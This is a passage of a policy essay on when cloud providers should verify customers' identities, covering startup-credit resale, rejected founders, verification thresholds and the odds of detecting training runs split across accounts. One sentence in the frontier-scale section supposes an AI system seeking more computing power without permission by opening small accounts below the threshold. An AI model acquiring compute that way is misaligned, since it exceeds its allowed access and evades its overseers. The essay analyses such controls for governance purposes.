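Published evidence of misuse is surprisingly scarce, given the size of the awards. The main case is Ecomagent, the service that claimed to use startup credit to sell cheap access to Claude and other models. Okta reported to AWS and Google "apparent abuse" of startup programmes by Ecomagent and similar services, but it doesn't identify any company that applied for the credit.

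Ecomagent's claim also appears to conflict with Google's terms. Its website suggested that it reached Claude through Google's cloud, but Google says its startup credit doesn't cover other companies' models. Ecomagent may have used another credit or invented the story to reassure customers, or Google may have applied different terms at the time. AWS credit does cover Claude, so it would be easier to resell this way.

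An older case shows the risk of taking an applicant's word for who he is. The Next Web's *Alleged $5M cryptocurrency fraud made this guy one of AWS’ biggest clients* (2019) reports that US prosecutors accused a Singaporean man, Matthew Ho, of posing as a real Californian games developer and using stolen identities and cards. He allegedly used more than $5 million of computing from AWS and Google to mine cryptocurrency without paying. The case concerned unpaid bills, not startup credit, but checking only whether the developer existed would not have exposed the alleged impersonation, because he was a real person.

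Neither case involves a shell company, which exists only on paper, obtaining startup credits. Providers may be catching such applicants, missing them or not disclosing them. AWS, Google and Microsoft could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many awards they cancel for fraud and how much credit the recipients had already used.

In its February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic says it has "strengthened verification" for education, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most. These accounts are used to query Claude, not to rent machines. Anthropic doesn't describe the new checks, say whether they reduced fraud or give separate numbers for startups. Stricter checks could put off young companies that might become large customers, so Anthropic probably saw enough abuse to think they were worthwhile.

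### Honest founders who don't qualify

Some honest founders can't pass even a fairly simple company check. A founder who hasn't yet registered a company can't get past Microsoft's first stage, and she may not want to pay for registration before she knows whether her product works. AWS's smaller awards suit her better, since she mainly needs a website to qualify.

Registered companies can fail these checks too. In *Unable to Verify Business for Microsoft for Startups, Blocking Progress and Credits*, Sandeep S (2025) says Microsoft's automated check kept rejecting his Indian company without a clear reason, although he had supplied its registration, tax certificate and directors' IDs. The company's existing credits were due to expire in just over two weeks. In *Azure for Startups Business verification rejected*, Pu (2026) describes a similar refusal for a one-person business in China. He suspects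 the software couldn't match Chinese registration records with the English details he had entered. Bommali asked Microsoft to reconsider a company registered in the United Arab Emirates.

We can't tell from three complaints how often the check fails, or whether it fails more often outside the US and Europe. But an error can be final. An earlier Microsoft offer, described in *Get up to $5,000 in Azure credits*, allowed each startup only one attempt at verification. A company that failed could keep the first $1,000 but got nothing more. Microsoft said the check helped prevent fraudulent use of the credits. That is a good reason to have the check, but not to refuse to look again at a rejected company's papers.

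Checks for repeat applicants can also catch experienced founders. One Microsoft Tech Community user says Microsoft rejected his new company because his LinkedIn profile was linked to his previous company. Founders often start several companies, so the provider should treat a match as a reason to ask about the earlier company, not as proof of fraud.

Requiring referrals excludes many more people. At AWS, a startup with the right referral code can get 40 times as much as one without. Google doesn't count money from individual "angel" investors, friends and family, crowdfunding or government grants towards eligibility for its largest awards. A founder in a city with no venture capital firms may have a real product and paying customers but still be limited to $2,000. Microsoft doesn't publish its list of partner investors, so she can't look up whom to approach.

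In 2022 Microsoft described the need for venture capital or outside validation as a barrier and said it would help founders without either, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). It later offered at least $100,000 in credits to startups with a referral and up to $5,000 to the rest. More recently, Microsoft announced that all startups now apply the same way, although those with a partner investor still get more.

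Some referrals are also better evidence of identity than others. An investor who has put $1 million into a company has probably met its founders and checked who owns it. A deals website may know much less about its members, and InnMind advertises that its members can apply to AWS with its provider code. AWS can offer smaller awards through organisations that do less checking, but it doesn't publish what each one checks.

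### Which check would add most?

The best check depends on the size of the award, because fraudsters will spend more to get a larger one. Suppose they can resell credit for 10% of its face value, the middle of Poison Claude's price range, and that a plausible shell company costs $500 to set up.

| Credit awarded | Income from resale | Profit after paying for the shell company |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | −$400 |
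| $5,000 | $500 | $0 |
| $25,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $9,500 |

On these assumptions, requiring a registered company makes fraud unprofitable up to about $5,000, the level at which Microsoft uses this check. It does little to protect a $100,000 award. It also doesn't protect the first $1,000 at Microsoft, because an applicant needs only an acceptable LinkedIn profile to get it, which makes this stage effectively a large free trial.

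For larger awards, the provider should confirm who controls the company and that the applicant acts for it. A fraudster with ten shell companies would then need a different owner for each, or the provider could notice that one person controlled them all. The check would also have made the games developer harder to impersonate. It wouldn't stop someone who paid strangers to pose as owners.

Checking a company and its owners costs very little compared with the credit. Didit charges from $2 to check a company and $0.33 for each owner, so checking one with four owners would cost about $3.32. A $500 bank-style review would cost 0.5% of a $100,000 award, although it would make no sense for a $1,000 one. For $500, a member of staff could read the papers of an Indian or Chinese company that the software had rejected.

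Identity checks also intrude less on founders' privacy than on hobbyists'. Many company registers already publish directors' names, and founders usually give their names to the investors and customers they want to attract.

Releasing credit in stages can limit what the provider loses when these checks fail. If a provider approves five fake startups for $100,000 each and hands over all the credit at once, it loses $500,000. If it first releases $5,000 to each and a review identifies four of the fakes before it releases the rest, it loses $20,000 to those four and $100,000 to the fifth, or $120,000 in total. If the review identifies none of them, the provider still loses $500,000.

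Microsoft's stages are a fairly weak test of honesty, because they mostly measure how much of Azure a startup uses. Someone reselling access to AI models needs only one service. The requirement to use five or more may get in their way, but they could run others just to qualify. An honest startup with a simple product may not need five. The stages also encourage startups to become bigger Azure customers, which was probably much of their purpose. A provider worried about fraud would learn more by checking whether the product exists and whether the startup's usage fits it.

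Releasing credits in stages can also delay an AI startup that needs GPUs immediately. Renting eight H100s for 30 days at $3 an hour each costs $17,280, more than three times a $5,000 first stage. Startups with a partner investor can often skip the early stages, so the delay mainly affects founders with less money.

A provider could also let founders without an investor's referral skip the early stages if they proved who owned the company and showed a working product. It might still refuse them $200,000 in credits, because an investor's backing is some evidence that the company will grow into a paying customer, and an identity check isn't. But the company's prospects are irrelevant to a rule meant to establish who is using the machines, so that rule should accept verified owners with or without a referral.

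## Where could the floor for verification sit?

A rule that requires providers to verify their customers must also specify when. Providers could check customers when they sign up, first pay, ask for GPUs, pass a certain level of use or do something suspicious. They could also check only the few companies that rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. The choice determines which customers never have to show a document and which kinds of abuse providers can detect only by other means.

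### Sign-up or first payment

A provider that checks everyone at sign-up has no floor. Flow Swiss does this for its trial, and the 2024 US proposal would require it for foreign customers. Only a check at sign-up would force a phisher who needs one $5 server for two days to show or fake an identity before he does any harm. He could still get past it with stolen documents or a hijacked account.

A check at first payment would exempt free tiers and trials. Miners and credit resellers look for free accounts, so they would never be checked, while a student who moved from a free machine to a $5 one would have to prove her identity. A startup with $100,000 in credit could use 40,000 H100-hours, at $2.50 each, before it paid anything. The rule could count credit as payment, but then a $200 trial would count too, and most customers would again face a check at sign-up.

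The best argument for checking identity at first payment is that it could help prevent card fraud. If a provider compared the name on a card with the name on a passport, miners like the PurpleUrchin group would find it harder to run up unpaid bills. But the provider bears that loss, so it can decide for itself whether to check. None of the proposals discussed so far would require a document check at first payment.

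### When the customer asks for GPUs

New customers of AWS and Google Cloud often have to take an extra step before they can rent GPUs, so a provider could add an identity check there without slowing down customers who only want to host a website. The check would cover the accounts that matter most for AI training. It would miss spam, phishing and password guessing, which don't need GPUs. It would also miss people who resell trial credit through Bedrock, because they query models on AWS's chips and never rent a GPU.

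A check on every GPU would be too broad, though. A student who rents one H100 for a four-hour exercise spends $10, and there is little reason for her to face the same check as a company renting 64 of them. The rule could instead depend on the type of chip and how many the customer uses at once. A higher limit on that number would let someone do more fine-tuning of an open model without being identified.

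Heim and colleagues propose a check of this kind for much larger customers. A provider would list which of its hardware combinations could efficiently train a frontier model, and verify any customer who requested one of those combinations. It would also ask what the customer planned to run and check the answer against data such as network traffic. The provider can verify the customer before the work starts because the requirement depends on the hardware requested.

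### When use passes a set level

A provider could also wait to check a customer's identity until the customer has used a certain amount of computing, or spent a certain amount of money, over a set period. PeaceWeb, a cloud provider that cites Dutch anti-money-laundering law, checks customers only after they reach an "income threshold". It then asks for personal identification, company registration and the names of anyone who owns more than 25% of the business, and it may restrict the account until the customer passes.

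PeaceWeb doesn't state the threshold in its policy. Keeping it secret makes it harder for a fraudster to stay just below it, but an honest customer can't tell when she might lose access to her server. Advance warnings would help her. Egan and Heim would have providers set alerts at 50% and 80% of a much higher threshold to see which customers are getting close. With a $500 floor, the provider could write to the customer at $250 and again at $400, so that she could finish the check before it interrupted her work.

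Spending is easy to measure because providers already bill for it, but a busy website can cost $500 to run without doing any AI training. A fixed dollar amount also buys more computing as prices fall. The rule should count cloud credits at face value, because counting only cash payments would miss startups that rely on credits. A floor in FLOP would fit AI training better but would be useless against phishing.

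*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a usage threshold as part of a system for pausing dangerous AI training worldwide. Providers would verify large users, record the stated purpose of their projects, and refuse to supply unverified customers with computing above the threshold. The paper also considers limits built into the chips themselves, but acknowledges that developers might get around these by splitting one training run into many smaller ones. Developers might get around a spending or computing floor in the same way.

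### When an account looks suspicious

A cloud provider could ask for documents only when it suspects abuse, as Anthropic says it does with people who query Claude. This would spare most honest customers, though most of those asked would still be honest.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 10,000 of them abusive, and asks for a document only when an account shows warning signs. If 80% of the abusive accounts and 5% of the honest ones show those signs, the provider asks 8,000 abusers and 49,500 honest customers. About 86% of the people it asks have done nothing wrong, but it never asks the other 940,500 honest customers. The 2,000 abusers it misses are probably the most careful ones.

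The real rates could be better or worse than these assumptions. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified with 95% accuracy the type of AI model a machine was running, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Mistakenly asking someone for a document does less harm, as long as honest people can pass the check and appeal if they fail.

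However, these mistakes will affect some groups more than others. A provider that treats a VPN, a foreign bank card or a mismatch between address and location as a warning sign will ask migrants and privacy-conscious people to verify their identity more often than other customers, and they may never find out why.

### Only at the scale of frontier training

The strongest case for exempting small accounts comes from researchers who want governments to watch AI training closely. Egan and Heim propose checking a customer's identity only if its total computing approaches the amount used to train the largest models of the day. They suggest starting at the level of GPT-4, which they say cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and a general description of what the computing was for. It would cut off any customer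 that reached the threshold without completing the check.

Heim and Egan (2023) applied this idea to export controls in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper covers only rented AI chips that are already under export controls. The threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer would need about 48,000 H100s for 60 days to reach it, which would cost at least $350 million at the paper's assumed 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour.

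The main advantage of a high floor is that few customers would need checking, so a cloud provider could check each one much more thoroughly. Banks, as Heim and Egan point out, have to check every customer, and financial firms in the US and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Such a report would be excessive for a student with a free server, but it makes sense when an unknown buyer wants 48,000 chips and may be hiding behind a shell company.

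Egan and Heim say the check would also help by confirming that a real legal entity was renting the chips. An AI system trying to obtain more computing power without permission would fail the check, but it could still open small accounts below the threshold.

Under these researchers' proposals, customers below the line could still face some scrutiny. Heim and Egan want providers to report every six months how much computing customers in each region are renting. A sudden rise in smaller purchases might mean that someone was splitting a large job to stay below the line. The two also say the government could combine their scheme with its broader plan for cloud customers, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest. Heim and colleagues say safety rules could be waived for smaller customers, but they take no position on whether checking all foreign customers would reduce hacking.

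I think the high threshold is a much better way to find dangerous training runs than checking small accounts. It does almost nothing about mining or phishing, which it isn't meant to address. The bigger problem is that the right number keeps changing. In 2023, 10²⁶ FLOP was more than any existing model had used, according to Heim and Egan, but by the end of 2025 the largest models had used about six times as much. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run now costs about $176 million, half the 2023 estimate. Regulators would have to revise the threshold regularly, as both papers recommend.

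Heim and colleagues also argue that a threshold just above today's models would make it difficult to split work among providers to stay below it. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer training such a model would have to use more than ten providers. A developer content with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however, would need only two.

| Where the floor sits | Who gets checked | What passes beneath it | Who favours it, or something close |
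|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Everyone | Stolen or borrowed identities, hijacked accounts | BIS's 2024 proposal, for foreign customers; Flow Swiss |
| First payment | Anyone who buys something | Mining, credit resale and phishing from free accounts | None of the proposals discussed here |
| GPU access | Anyone who wants GPUs, or more than a set number | Spam, phishing, resale of access to AI models | Heim and colleagues, for frontier-scale hardware |
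| Spending or computing over a period | Customers above a set total | Cheap attacks, and use split among accounts that nobody links | PeaceWeb; Al Ramiah and colleagues, for large AI users |
| Signs of risk | Accounts that look suspicious | Careful abusers who look ordinary | Anthropic, for people who query Claude |
| Frontier scale | A few very large customers | Nearly all abuse of small accounts, fine-tuning of open models | Egan and Heim; Heim and Egan; Heim and colleagues |

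### What banks and Android do about small users

For decades, US banks have reported cash transactions above a public threshold of $10,000. Splitting deposits to avoid these reports, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was earned legally. But a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 twice a week without meaning to avoid the reports has done nothing wrong.

A cloud rule could include a similar offence. A company could still use three providers for reliability, but doing so to avoid an identity check would be illegal. This might deter an ordinary business with a reputation to protect, but it wouldn't deter a fraudster who was already using stolen cards.

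Enforcement also affects compliance and avoidance. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid them. A cloud regulator should likewise expect more splitting once providers start to take the floor seriously.

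The comparison with banks is limited because their $10,000 threshold is for reporting transactions, and a bank has normally identified the account holder long before then. It can therefore add up one person's deposits across several accounts. A cloud provider with a $10,000 identity floor would find it much harder to add up a person's spending, because it wouldn't have identified that person yet.

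Basic bank accounts and prepaid cards are a closer comparison. Some countries allow lighter identity checks on those that can hold only small sums. The limit makes up for knowing less about the holder. The limits on a free cloud machine with no GPUs work in much the same way, except that it is easier to cap the money in an account than the harm someone can do with a server.

Google has just had to decide how to treat hobbyists in another identity scheme, as it starts to require developers of Android apps to verify who they are, even if they distribute their apps outside its store. Google's *Android developer verification* says enforcement starts in some regions on 30 September 2026 and extends worldwide in 2027. Android devices in those first regions will block apps whose developers haven't verified their identity and registered the apps by the deadline, according to Google's *Frequently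 asked questions*.

After a backlash from developers, Google added an account with fewer requirements for students and hobbyists. Biometric Update's *Google tries to calm backlash over Android developer verification* (2026) reports that they can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing government ID or paying a fee, but each device must be explicitly authorised. Google recommends full verification for organisations and professional developers who want to distribute widely. Google's *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe* also describes an "advanced flow" that lets experienced users install apps from unverified developers.

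Google's floor limits harm more directly than a spending limit does, because a malicious app on 20 devices can harm only about 20 people. A cloud account with a $500 limit could still host a phishing page that reaches thousands, since the server might cost only $5. Cloud providers could instead restrict what unverified accounts can do with their machines, for example by blocking outgoing email or capping traffic.

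Splitting activity across accounts is also harder under Google's scheme. Someone who opened 100 hobbyist accounts could reach 2,000 devices, but would have to get each device authorised. It is too early to know whether hobbyist accounts will attract abuse, or whether hobbyists will find 20 devices enough.

### Why the floor must count linked accounts

A floor based on use has to apply to the customer, not to each account. Otherwise, a person could open 40 accounts under a $500 floor, spend $499 on each, and use nearly $20,000 of computing without showing an identity document. If the provider notices that the accounts share a payment card and combines their spending, the person crosses the floor with the second account.

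The provider also needs to add up use over a long enough period. If the count resets every month, a customer who runs a job for three months can use about three times the threshold without being checked. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of use as well as the total. A customer who runs 30,000 H100s for one day uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, or only 1% of a 10²⁶ threshold, but may be doing one day's work on a much longer run before moving to another provider. The provider would see the high rate of use from the number of chips.

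Some of the links between accounts will be wrong, as with the university class described earlier. If its 30 students each used $20 of computing, a provider that treated them as one customer would see $600 of use and ask them all for identification. The provider could avoid this by asking the lecturer to confirm the course, or by requiring stronger evidence than a shared network, such as a shared payment card, before combining very small accounts.

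Adding up use across different providers is harder still. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, the matching technique mentioned earlier, but only on their lists of customers near the threshold. Each list would contain a few large companies if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, but a great many ordinary developers if it were $500. Providers would then be sharing far more personal information to catch much smaller jobs.

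### How likely is a split run to be discovered?

If the floor were $10,000 of total use, a developer could rent 4,000 H100-hours per account at $2.50 an hour without showing any documents. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second and the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, each account would supply about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 17,500 accounts.

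If the provider has a chance *p* of discovering each account during the run, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that it finds at least one of *n* accounts is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes that *p* is 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Accounts needed | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 18 | 1.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 176 | 16% |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,750 | 83% |
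| 10²⁶ | About 17,500 | More than 99.999% |

Even a provider that catches only one in every 1,000 accounts is almost certain to find part of the largest run, but it will probably miss all of a run of 10²³ FLOP. Its chance of catching at least one account reaches 50% when a run uses about 690 accounts, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A lower floor makes smaller runs easier to detect. With a floor of $500, a run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 350 accounts, and the chance of finding at least one of them rises to 30%. But that assumes small accounts are as easy to discover as larger ones, which is probably too optimistic. The provider would also have to check far more honest customers.

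On average, the provider would find 17 or 18 of the 17,500 accounts, and the developer could replace them. Finding those few would help stop the run only if it led the provider to the others.

The assumption of independence also matters because one developer's accounts resemble one another, which can help either side. Suppose he uses ten methods to open his accounts, and the provider detects either all the accounts opened by a given method or none of them. If the chance of detection is still 0.1% for each method, the provider has only ten chances to find him instead of 17,500, and its chance of finding anything falls to about 1%. If it does detect one of the methods, though, it may find 1,750 accounts at once.

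Similar accounts can also be easier to find. The 18 accounts in the smallest run might each look ordinary but share a payment card. If the provider has a 50% chance of noticing the shared card, its chance of finding the run is at least 50%, compared with 1.8% in the table. A careful developer would use different cards and sign-up details and spread the accounts over several providers, so the true figure could also be close to the table's. Nobody has published a measured value for *p*, so the table is mainly useful for showing how much the answer depends on the number of accounts.

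### Could a combination work better?

A check suited to a phisher with $5 won't suit a developer with $176 million, so a rule might use several of these floors together. One version could work like this:

- A customer needs no document while using fewer than eight data-centre GPUs at once and less than $500 of services, including credit, in any 90 days.
- The provider checks the customer's identity before either limit is passed, and adds linked accounts together.
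- The provider can ask sooner if it sees specific signs of abuse, but must offer an appeal.
- Customers near the scale of frontier training face a thorough review of the company and its owners.

The $500 and eight-GPU thresholds are illustrative. Under them, a student could use up a $300 trial or rent one H100 for nearly 200 hours without proving their identity. A startup with $25,000 in credit would face a check early, when it has plenty to gain from passing.

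BIS would have a serious objection, because the attackers it had in mind in 2024 would stay below $500 and never face an identity check unless they did something suspicious. The provider could block outgoing email and limit traffic on unverified machines, but a phishing page doesn't need to send email or handle much traffic. So investigators would lose the names of some careless criminals who might have used their own documents. How much this matters depends on how many there are, and neither BIS nor its critics have published a figure. More capable attackers would probably have used someone else's identity anyway, as the White House's telecoms advisers argued.

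The combination would also leave credit resellers largely unaffected. A service such as Poison Claude can collect $200 in credit on each AWS account and keep every account below the floor. To catch this, the provider would have to notice many new accounts sending similar requests to the same AI model. If it couldn't, it would need to require an identity check or a deposit before giving out credit.

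People worried about AI training might say that the document check is too easy to beat. If a false identity costs $80, as in the earlier example, 18 of them cost $1,440. The expense won't stop anyone, because it is less than 1% of the $176,000 that a run of 10²³ FLOP costs at $2.50 an hour. The check would still make it harder to reuse one identity for all 18 accounts and would leave investigators evidence to follow, but it shouldn't give regulators much confidence that they have found every run of this size.

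Critics of broad identity checks would object that a provider allowed to ask for a passport whenever it sees "signs of abuse" may end up asking anyone it likes. The rule could reduce this risk by requiring the provider to record its reason and publish how many honest customers it had asked by mistake. Critics would also worry about the floor falling over time, which would be harder to prevent. The $10,000 threshold for US banks, set in the 1970s, stayed the same for decades while prices rose several times over, so it gradually covered smaller sums in real terms. A cloud floor in dollars would need to rise with inflation, even though falling chip prices might give regulators a reason to lower it.

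I think the best objection is to the middle tier, the check at $500 or eight GPUs. It would do little about phishing, which needs neither, or frontier training, which needs far more. It would mainly help with cryptocurrency mining, unpaid bills and the misuse of fine-tuned open models. Providers already have a financial reason to deal with the first two, and people can fine-tune a small model on a gaming card at home.

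If the aim is to find large training runs, a compulsory floor of $10,000 would work almost as well as a lower one. Someone would still need 17,500 accounts to keep a run of 10²⁶ FLOP below the floor, and almost no students or hobbyists would have to show a document. Providers could still choose a lower floor if fraud made it worthwhile.

The higher floor would also help small hosting companies. Heim and colleagues warn that new duties on providers can keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the largest ones. A company that rents servers for $5 to $100 a month would rarely have a customer above $10,000, so it could send those few to an outside verification service instead of building a check into its sign-up page.
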